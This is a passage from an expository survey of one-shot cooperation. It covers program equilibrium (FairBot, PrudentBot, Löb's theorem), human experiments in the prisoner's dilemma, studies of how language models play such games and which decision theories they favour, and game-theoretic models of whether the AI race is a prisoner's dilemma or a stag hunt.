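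The program is fragile, as Howard noticed, because a few blank spaces are enough to prevent cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot and compares a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues), Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of mathematical logic, so the two inventors' programs would have defected against each other. A programmer can add a list of other acceptable programs, but that helps only if the programmers anticipated one another.

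### Programs that look for proofs

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its choice. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither finishes.

Barasz and colleagues study programs that try to prove what the other program will do. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It never gets 0, as long as its proof system proves no falsehoods. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if the other provably does, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation.

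In fact they always cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, in which one can also state and prove facts about what the system can prove. Löb showed that if such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X itself. For two FairBots, let X be the statement that both cooperate:

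1. Suppose X is provable. Then it is also provable that each FairBot cooperates with the other.
2. Each FairBot finds the proof about the other, and so cooperates.
3. Therefore, if X is provable, X is true. This follows from the two programs' code, so the system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove X.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof, and both cooperate.

The fourth step seems to produce a proof from nothing, so here is why Löb's theorem holds. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then X is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove the equivalent sentence and verify that L is provable, so it can prove X. By the third step above, X is then true. So if L is provable, X is true. This statement is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L. Since L is provable, X follows.

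The result depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it seems more generous than FairBot. The proof uses the same five steps, with X now the statement that both programs defect.

FairBot is far less fragile than CliqueBot. Two versions in different programming languages will cooperate, and so will some versions that use different systems of proof. A FairBot that checked every possible proof would never finish if none existed, but a practical version can stop at a maximum proof length. Two such programs still cooperate if the maximum is high enough.

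Barasz and colleagues object that FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, earning 3 when it could earn 5 by defecting. They propose PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program defects against a program that always defects. A program that cooperates with everyone fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. The table shows what each row's program earns against each column's program.

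| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot has to check how the other program treats a third party. FairBot provably cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with it, so it treats such a program just as an unconditional cooperator would. Barasz and colleagues prove that no program of this general kind can both cooperate with FairBot and exploit the unconditional cooperator if it checks only how its opponent treats it. PrudentBot also needs a slightly stronger system for its second proof. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof of cooperation, and a consistent system of this sort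 can't prove that a statement is unprovable in that same system.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting a program that cooperates with everyone, which may seem unkind, by jokingly comparing the program to a common cold virus. The virus has in a sense cooperated with its host by not making it much sicker, but nobody thinks the host should repay it by infecting friends. In Peter Danielson's earlier work on readable agents, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strategies also differ in how they treat unconditional cooperators. His version of constrained maximization cooperates with them and gets 3, while a strategy he calls reciprocal cooperation exploits them and gets 5.

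Barasz and colleagues don't claim to have shown that rational agents in general will cooperate. Their programs exchange code perfectly and may need impractically long computations. They think people's ability to read each other is only slightly like this exchange, and that governments and corporations may be closer to it, though not in any straightforward way.

### Programs that simulate each other

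In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld found a simpler way to avoid endless simulation. His program cooperates immediately with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that choice. When two copies meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates immediately. Every program in the chain then copies that choice, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average.

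This program can't avoid exploitation entirely, since it cooperates with a constant defector 5% of the time. That raises the defector's average from 1 to 1.2, which is still much less than the 3 available from cooperating. A subtler opponent might defect only occasionally. Suppose it cooperates with probability *c*. With the standard payoffs, it averages:

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*c* − (1 − ε)*c*²

The opponent's expected payoff is highest at *c* = 1 as long as ε is at most one third. Above that, the copying is too unreliable, and an opponent can gain by sometimes defecting. With ε at 0.05, always cooperating is the best reply, so two copies of the program form a program equilibrium.

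Oesterheld's program shares FairBot's main advantage, which is that it responds to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. It is also much easier to build because it doesn't have to search for proofs. But it doesn't generally work with three or more players. In 2025 Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalized the method to larger groups and a much wider range of outcomes. They found that simulating programs can do more when they share random numbers, and that without shared random numbers these programs can't reach every outcome that code-comparing programs can.

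### Choosing which program to submit

Individual maximization dominates when rules are hidden, however many levels a player adds, but no program dominates when programs can read each other. Barasz and colleagues point out that for any program, including one that always defects, there could be an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Choosing a program is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, and the regress objection fails, provided that the players can be sure the code they read is the code that will run. Section 10 discusses the separate problem of verifying this.

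Readable programs allow too many equilibria. Two programs that always defect form one, since no program can get more than 1 from a constant defector. Tennenholtz proved that programs can also sustain any expected payoffs that the players could produce in the original game, with or without randomizing independently, as long as each player gets more than she could guarantee alone. In the standard dilemma, she can guarantee herself 1.

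Some of these outcomes are very unequal. Suppose Column's program cooperates 40% of the time with any program that always cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Row's program cooperates if Column's code is exactly this, and otherwise defects. Row then averages 1.2 and Column 4.2. This is also an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching programs. Column's program would defect if Row's didn't always cooperate with it, and Row's would defect if Column submitted anything else, so whoever switched would get at most 1. Row would prefer the equilibrium in which both get 3. But if she submits CliqueBot while Column submits the program described here, both programs defect and each player gets 1.

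The order of moves can also matter. If Column publishes his greedy program first and can't change it, Row's best reply is to accept 1.2. Each player therefore has a reason to commit first, or to become known for ignoring programs published early. If both commit early to greedy programs, they may end up with 1 each, the result that visible rules were supposed to prevent.

In the standard dilemma, mutual cooperation is an obvious outcome to settle on, and different programs such as FairBot and PrudentBot reach it without any arrangement between their programmers. Other games have no such obvious outcome. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of their programs turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem, but offer no guidance on how to solve it. In their example, three agents who can read each other's code must divide a fixed prize, which they lose unless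 a majority accepts the same division.

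## How people and AI models choose in one-shot dilemmas

In 1983 Hofstadter tested his theory of superrationality by writing to twenty friends and proposing that each play a single round against each of the other nineteen, with *Scientific American* paying the standard payoffs in dollars. Each would receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. The players couldn't consult anyone, and he asked them to maximize their own winnings rather than try to beat the others. They phoned in their choices and reasons. Hofstadter (1985) reports in *Metamagical Themas* that fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector won $43 and each cooperator $15.

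Hofstadter had hoped that most players would cooperate. Those who did also disappointed him, because none whose reasons he printed had used his argument. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, but a true one-shot game excludes concerns about reputation.

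Scott Buresh, who defected, assumed that the others were going through the same thoughts as he was. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he predicted that about a third of the group would cooperate, which was nearly right. But he then treated that number as fixed and worked out that defecting paid more. As causal decision theory recommends, he used his resemblance to the others to predict their choices but not to make his own.

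Hofstadter's experiment was not quite a fair test of superrationality, because his letter described the players as very bright but didn't say that all of them were rational and would choose by reasoning alone. He later wished he had said so. The results also can't show how often people in general cooperate, since the players were twenty of his friends.

### Why people cooperate

People who cooperate may care about the other player's payoff, expect the other player to match their choice, or reason as members of a group. All three reasons lead to cooperation with a similar partner whose choice is hidden, so an experimenter can't distinguish them by counting cooperators. Their predictions differ when a player knows what her partner has done or thinks her partner is nothing like her. The table gives the predictions for the standard payoffs.

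| Partner | Player cares equally about both payoffs | Player expects similar people to match | Player reasons as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, choice unknown | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Very different, choice unknown | Cooperate | Defect | Depends on whether she sees a group |
| Known to have cooperated | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Known to have defected | Cooperate | Defect | Depends on the theory |

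Shafir and Tversky (1992) made the most useful comparison in *Thinking through uncertainty*. Students played a series of one-shot dilemmas, each against a different opponent, and sometimes learned the opponent's choice before making their own. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

This pattern violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, someone who would defect after learning the opponent's choice, whichever it was, should also defect without knowing it. If the students had followed the principle, they would have cooperated between 3% and 16% of the time when they didn't know the opponent's choice.

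Kindness can't explain the difference, because a kind player has at least as much reason to cooperate with someone who has already cooperated. Team reasoning doesn't explain it well either, since a team reasoner should still cooperate after learning that her partner has. The extra cooperation disappeared once the students knew the opponent's choice. Hoping for a match would fit this pattern, because that hope makes sense only while the other choice is unknown.

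Shafir and Tversky preferred the explanation that people facing an uncertain situation often fail to work through what they would do in each case, and they interpreted behavior in Newcomb's problem the same way. They also discussed "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something already settled, without really believing that they can. Cognitive scientists have since reproduced the students' pattern with a model in which players estimate what each option is worth from a few imagined outcomes. The model doesn't require them to believe that their choices will match.

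An experiment could separate these explanations by asking players, before they choose, what they would do if they knew the other player had cooperated and what they would do if they knew the other player had defected. Players who hadn't thought it through would see that they would defect either way, and would switch to defecting. Superrational players would agree that they would defect in each case but still cooperate, because they think their choice is evidence of what the other player will do. The three percentages don't distinguish between these two kinds of player. They are good evidence that kindness wasn't the main cause of the cooperation, but much weaker evidence that anyone was reasoning as Hofstadter recommends.

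### Perceived similarity

The psychologist Ilan Fischer tested the idea of matching more directly. In his theory, a person cooperates when she thinks the chance that her partner will choose as she does is above a threshold set by the payoffs. Evidential decision theory gives the same threshold (section 4). In an experiment with 215 undergraduates, he used two sets of payoffs with different thresholds and led the students to see their partners as more or less similar to themselves. The table shows how many cooperated.

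| Threshold | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 33% | 59% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 34% |

As Fischer predicted, students cooperated more when their partners seemed similar to them, and more when the threshold was lower. In another test, greater similarity raised cooperation from 67% to 80% at a lower threshold and from 40% to 70% at a higher one.

Kindness fits these results almost as well as matching does. People tend to like those who resemble them, and may help them for reasons unrelated to predicting their choices. In experiments, for example, people have been more helpful to a stranger who shares their birthday.

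Changing the payoffs doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a player who cooperates gives up *c* points and her partner gains *b* points. The matching threshold is then 1/2 + *c*/(2*b*). A player who expects no match, but values each of her partner's points at a fraction *w* of her own, cooperates when *w* is greater than *c*/*b*. Both thresholds fall when *c*/*b* falls. For example, lowering the matching threshold from 0.80 to 0.63 also lowers the threshold for *w* from 0.60 to 0.26, so kind people would cooperate more too.

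Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger found in 1999 that identical twins, the nearest thing to human copies, reached mutual cooperation more often than fraternal twins. But the twins played many rounds, so they could reward and punish each other. Identical twins are also often closer emotionally than fraternal twins, and find it easier to think of themselves as "we". Expecting a twin to make the same choice, caring about the twin, and thinking as a "we" would therefore all predict the result. A better test would be a single round in which some of the twins learned that their sibling had already cooperated. Those who had been counting on a match would then defect, while those who cared about their sibling would still cooperate.

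### Language models playing strangers

Experimenters can control what a language model knows about its partner far more tightly than they can control what a person knows. They can also compare models that answer immediately with models that first write out a long chain of reasoning.

Among models from 2024 and 2025, reasoning tended to reduce cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) used a dilemma in which two players start with 100 points each. Each player can keep her points or give them to her partner, who receives double. Both end with 200 points if both give and 100 if both keep. If only one gives, she ends with nothing and her partner has 300. Models that did not reason before choosing gave more often than models that did.

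*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a similar contrast in a public goods game, in which several players each decide how much to put into a common pot. The pot then grows and pays out equally to everyone, so the group gains from each contribution but the contributor loses. According to Long and Teplica's summary in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), seven models played fifteen rounds. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series often defected, while the others mostly cooperated.

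In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models a one-shot dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which are the giving game's payoffs divided by 100. When the instructions said nothing about the partner, eight models defected essentially every time. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, chose more or less at random.

The models were told to maximize their own points, so the results don't show how kind the models would be if they chose their own aims. But this instruction helps in testing decision rules, because a model that follows it has no reason to cooperate out of kindness, so something else must explain any cooperation.

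### Telling a model how similar its partner is

Kundu and colleagues then told each model that its partner's decision-making was a given percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They explained that the percentage measured how similarly the two reasoned about the same strategic problem, and that the partner had received the same information. They collected ten answers from each model at each level.

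Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. They were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The other three behaved differently:

- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Its reasoning treated the partner as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often, 70% of the time, at 80% similarity, then fell back to 0% as similarity rose further.
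- GPT-4o kept choosing at random, cooperating only slightly more as similarity rose.

The models' written reasoning suggests that most cooperators were trying to maximize their own payoffs. Another model checked each answer for seventeen kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own payoff was important throughout, and superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. Appeals to the players' total welfare were rare. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its choice, but here it matches the behavior, since a kind player would also have cooperated at 0% similarity.

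The level of similarity at which models switch to cooperating also suggests how they reason. A model told that its partner is 70% similar still has to guess what the partner does the other 30% of the time. If it assumes that the partner makes the opposite choice, the formula from section 4 gives a threshold of 75%. Most models instead assumed that the partner would otherwise play the textbook strategy and defect. With similarity *s*, cooperating is then worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 50%.

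Kundu and colleagues also ran a version in which each player received 3 extra points if the other cooperated, making the payoffs 6, 5, 1 and 0. The threshold for cooperating is now 60% if the partner is assumed to otherwise make the opposite choice, and 20% if it is assumed to otherwise defect. In this version and another with a bonus of 7 points, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated nearly all the time once similarity reached 10% to 30%, which fits the assumption that the partner otherwise defects. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10, which changes neither threshold, made no real difference to the models' choices.

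More reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to these calculations. So the finding that reasoning makes models less cooperative holds for strangers but not for similar partners. Extended reasoning seems to make a model apply its rule more consistently, and for most of these models that rule means defecting against strangers and cooperating with similar partners.

### What the models count as similarity

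A similarity score gives a player reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about the partner's choice, and the models were poor at judging whether it was. When Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from a particular set of questions, it made little difference to cooperation whether the questions concerned decision theory, moral dilemmas or everyday interests. Claude Haiku's odd decline in cooperation at high similarity disappeared when the instructions named any source for the score.

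Some models cooperated even when the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized such scores as noise, yet when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. This looks more like helping a stranger who has the same birthday than like evidential reasoning. Two models that react to the same meaningless number may well make the same choice, but a model that understood why would have no reason to think its partner was more likely to defect if it defected itself.

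The models also overestimated how alike they were. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, different models often gave different answers. But a model that read another's answers and reasoning usually judged itself and the other model to be very similar.

These similarity scores strongly affected how models played one another. Scores based on agreement about the exam questions led to defection almost every time, with an average payoff of 1.02. Scores based on moral choices or personality questions raised the average to between 1.71 and 1.73, recovering a little over 70% of the possible gain from cooperating. When the models judged their own similarity, the average ranged from 1.40 to 1.80. Their judgments often promoted cooperation but were not always accurate. A model that learned to scrutinize the score more carefully might cooperate less.

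### Models playing copies of themselves

Two copies of the same model with the same instructions reason alike, so it is much easier to justify believing that they will make the same choice than it is with two people. But models generate their answers partly at random. Two copies have the same probability of cooperating, and if that probability is 50%, they will make the same choice only half the time.

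*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* includes a sample of Kimi K2.6's reasoning from the start of training. Kimi was told that it faced another instance of itself. It first reasoned that defecting dominates, but then accepted the argument from symmetry and cooperated. It also mentioned Hofstadter and remarked that many similar puzzles are "designed to elicit this cooperation". Models are trained on the literature about the dilemma, which Hofstadter's friends didn't have as a hint, so a model's superrational answer may partly be a guess at what the questioner wants.

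Knowing that one faces a copy helps only in some games. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that models could partly exploit this knowledge when they needed to make the same choice, as in a stag hunt or a public goods game. The knowledge could hurt when they needed to make different choices, as in Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, because both copies tended to choose the same option. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones.

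In a repeated game, the effect of telling models they were playing themselves depended on their other instructions. Long and Teplica had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 play a twenty-round public goods game, with ten points to divide in each round. They told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself, although it was really playing a different model. Models told they were playing themselves contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round when both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, and 2.0 to 3.3 points more when both had instructions to maximize their own payoffs.

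The increase could come from expecting the other player to make the same choice, though in a repeated game it could also come from expecting the other player to return a favor. The decrease is harder to explain, because none of kindness, matching or team reasoning predicts it. When Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating them each round and stopped asking for reasons, no average difference was larger than 1.3 points. A model's response to its own name may therefore depend as much on the wording as on any reasoning about copies.

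### What models think of the theories

Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues compiled a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems to test models' views directly. Some questions measure whether a model can work out what causal and evidential decision theory recommend, and others which recommendation it agrees with.

Newer and more capable models tend to agree more with evidential decision theory. Oesterheld and his colleagues first found this pattern in models that were better at working out what each decision theory recommends. Anthropic found the same trend in 2026 when it assessed its model Claude Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of that assessment, describes the trend across models as nearly a straight line.

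It is less clear that these models favor evidential decision theory itself. Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses the theory. Functional decision theory, the later version of Yudkowsky's logical theory, gives the same answer as the evidential theory to almost all the questions, so the trend could equally reflect growing support for functional decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked which theory is correct.

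But support for functional decision theory doesn't explain most of the cases in which Opus 4.7 departs from the evidential answer. Cooper counted seventeen questions on which it didn't fully agree with that answer, after setting aside some that also test other things. She thought functional and evidential decision theory agree on thirteen of them. One resembles the licorice case from section 4, and Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of giving up the licorice. That choice is wrong under functional decision theory, and also under evidential decision theory if one accepts the tickle defense.

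A model's stated view can also depend on how the question is worded. Before Kimi was trained on dilemmas against copies, it never agreed in twenty attempts that cooperating with a copy is irrational; afterward, it agreed eighteen times. The researchers also asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose members mostly favor cooperating with a copy, recommends irrational behavior in that situation. Kimi answered no all twenty times, both before and after training.

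## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any leading AI company that slows down alone risks defeat. This description fits a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt equally well. A company that knew its rivals were going to slow down would race ahead in a prisoner's dilemma but would slow down too in a stag hunt.

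Researchers can't tell which game AI companies are in just by watching them race, because people can race even when it isn't in their interest, as Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She compares AI developers to rival cities that each hurry to pull a wooden horse through the gates without knowing whether it holds treasure or enemies. To identify the game, researchers have to make assumptions about what each side would gain and risk by racing.

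### When it pays to race against a slow rival

Most of the models concern two countries, usually the United States and China, but much of the arithmetic also applies to companies. The best-known model is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from RAND, where Flood and Dresher devised the original game. In this model, each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to risk, and exactly one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most or all economic and military tasks.

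The country that wins the race receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

Accelerating against a slow rival therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, at a cost of *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

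(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, so the left-hand side is 2.4. If *c* is 1, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 7.4, 6, 5 and 2.6, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, they are 5.4, 6, 3 and 0.6, which is a stag hunt. Despite their paper's title, Abraham and colleagues present both cases and don't estimate which one the world is in.

In their model, the danger gives a country reason to hold back only if its rival holds back too. Once the rival accelerates, both countries incur *c* whatever the first one does, so it might as well accelerate too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning further. In its model, a catastrophe harms everyone equally, so the harm cancels out when a player decides whether to deploy first, and greater danger doesn't deter anyone. This argument is persuasive if a rival would otherwise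 deploy. It doesn't apply if the rival would hold back, because deploying then creates a danger that nobody would otherwise face.

A philosophy teacher's 2026 essay on LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) with not building it at all. If neither side builds it, nothing changes, and both get 0. If somebody does, the winner gains *W* and the loser loses the same amount, unless the winner loses control of the system, which costs each side *D*. The two sides are equally likely to win if both build. Building against a rival that holds back is worthwhile only if the probability of losing control is below:

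*W* / (*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The essay argues that AI leaders should see themselves as above the threshold, since Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

This conclusion depends on how much a leader wants to win. One commenter on the essay points out that building superintelligence quickly could decide whether a particular executive dies of old age or lives almost forever, so *W* may be very large for that person. The essay also assumes that holding back removes the danger completely, but companies that only slow down would still take some risk.

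Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma", but for different reasons. They start from what advocates of racing already believe, which is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and put their own survival first. On these assumptions, a rival would see a state's superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and might attack. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be disastrous. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, provided it can trust the other to hold back.

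This is a good reply to people who hold those beliefs, but it doesn't transfer easily to companies. A company must answer to investors as well as worry about survival, and its competitors can't bomb its data centers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that people overestimate what a country would gain by racing. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that adding catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

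### An illustrative model

A small model shows how these assumptions change the game. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates. Two equally capable companies each choose to go slowly or to race. For each company, winning is worth 1, a rival's win is worth *v*, and catastrophe is worth 0. If both choose the same speed, each wins half the time, and a company that races alone always wins. The probability of catastrophe is 0.05 if both go slowly, *q*₁ if one races and *q*₂ if both race. The payoffs are:

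- T = 1 − *q*₁
- R = 0.95 × (1 + *v*)/2
- P = (1 − *q*₂) × (1 + *v*)/2
- S = (1 − *q*₁) × *v*

| *v* | *q*₁ | *q*₂ | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.16 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.10 | Stag hunt |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.855 | 0.27 | 0.40 | Slowing dominates |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.63 | 0.72 | Chicken |

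The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt in the table differ only in how dangerous racing is. With *v* at 0.2, a company gains by racing against a slow rival if *q*₁ is below 43%. Raising *v* to 0.8 lowers that threshold to 14.5%, because the company has less reason to care who wins. Companies that distrust each other will therefore see a prisoner's dilemma at levels of danger that would give companies that trust each other a reason to slow down.

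Slowing dominates if a rival's win is nearly as good as one's own and a second racer adds a lot of danger. In the table, joining a rival's race cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 50% to 30%, in return for an even chance of a slightly better prize. Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* comes close to this view in calling the contest between the West and China a "suicide race", in contrast to an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. The RAND model can't produce this result under its main assumptions, because a single racer already creates all the danger in that case.

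In a game of chicken, each company wants to do the opposite of what the other does. It would race if its rival went slowly, but if its rival were already racing, it would rather slow down than add to the danger. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic, but they too rely on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger.

All four games assume that both companies agree about the risks. Suppose instead that one puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% whatever anyone does. With *v* at 0.2, it values racing alone at 0.95, slowing alone at 0.19, and matching its rival at 0.57, whether both race or both slow. It will race, and it gains nothing from a joint slowdown. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, warns that people who doubt the risk may not fit either of the usual games, because they will rush ahead regardless and may not even want an agreement.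 Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, otherwise thinks the race could well resemble a stag hunt.

### How much trust a stag hunt needs

Even if the race is a stag hunt, cooperation may require a great deal of trust. In the table's stag hunt, a company should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

Katzke and Futerman's numbers are much more encouraging. They give each state 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two payoffs, which would make cooperating the better choice in every case.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if the other is more than one-ninth likely to do so. They conclude that even far from perfect inspections could keep an agreement together.

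In another, less reassuring example from the same paper, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and it considers that as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival will therefore build. With a 10% risk from building, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build. Katzke and Futerman can reply that the 10% leaves out the dangers of war and of a coup at home. If those raised the total risk of building to 40%, the United States would need to be only 60% sure.

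### Would AI companies choose alike?

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone gives a company no selfish reason to slow down, so the case for slowing has to rest on superrational or evidential reasoning. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the table, the formula from section 4 gives:

(0.80 − 0.16) / ((0.80 − 0.16) + (0.57 − 0.42)) ≈ 0.81

A company should slow down if it is more than 81% confident that its rival's choice will match its own, whichever choice it makes. If the rival would never slow down while the company raced, the company should slow down if the rival is more than 63% likely to slow down with it. If the rival would slow down 30% of the time even while the company raced, that likelihood has to be above 91%.

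The companies do have a lot in common. Researchers move between them; Lawfare, a website about law and national security, cites the philosopher Amanda Askell, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Their employees also share many fears. According to Axios, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition calling for an international framework that could slow development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes similar warnings from OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

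Shared fears don't necessarily lead companies to slow down together. The petition's signatories said competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone. Lawfare adds that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If they all reason this way, they will make the same choice, but that choice will be to race. A superrationalist would tell each company to notice this and choose the best common policy instead. But a company that did so would no longer be reasoning like the others, and it would need some evidence that they were changing their reasoning too.

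The available evidence mostly points the other way. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) observes that when one company refuses work on safety grounds, another is likely to take it on. OpenAI, for example, agreed to provide models for classified government networks while saying that it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns. Anthropic doesn't seem to expect rivals to match its restraint either. The company warned that an uncoordinated slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

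Companies also watch each other's products, spending and public statements closely. A company therefore learns little more about its rival from its own decision, just as Tanya learns little more from hers about an accomplice she has known for years.

The companies' circumstances differ too. Suppose one company is ahead and would win 80% of the time at equal speeds, though either would be certain to win by racing alone. With the other numbers from the prisoner's dilemma unchanged, the leader needs 75% confidence that its rival will make the same choice to justify going slow, and the follower needs 88%. The leader gains almost nothing by racing against a slow rival (0.80 instead of 0.798), while the follower more than doubles its payoff. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar imbalance between countries, where a frontrunner may pause while a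 laggard races. In its model, though, racing doesn't guarantee victory, so a laggard far enough behind has little hope of catching up, and the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two are nearly level.

Investors and governments also put pressure on each company, though not always equally. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in September 2026 "because the Chinese won't pause". American companies may share that worry, but it gives them a common reason to race. A Chinese company faces a different government and different investors.

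With more competitors, a company needs even more confidence that each rival will match its choice. Suppose each rival independently matches with the same probability, and the risk of catastrophe stays at 30% once two or more companies race. The required probability then rises from 0.81 to about 0.85 with three companies and about 0.88 with five. At 0.88, all four rivals would match only 60% of the time. The required probability rises less if additional racers add to the danger. If the risk with three racers were 40%, a company with two rivals would still need only about 0.81.

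Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of companies, all of them race even though each would expect to lose by achieving AGI. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Adding a competitor to the model also leads each company to spend a larger share of its resources on speed.

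Nobody has measured how often AI companies' choices would match on a decision this important. Their shared fears may well make a match more likely than not, but they don't come close to justifying 81% confidence in one, especially for a company that is behind.

### An argument from logical decision theory

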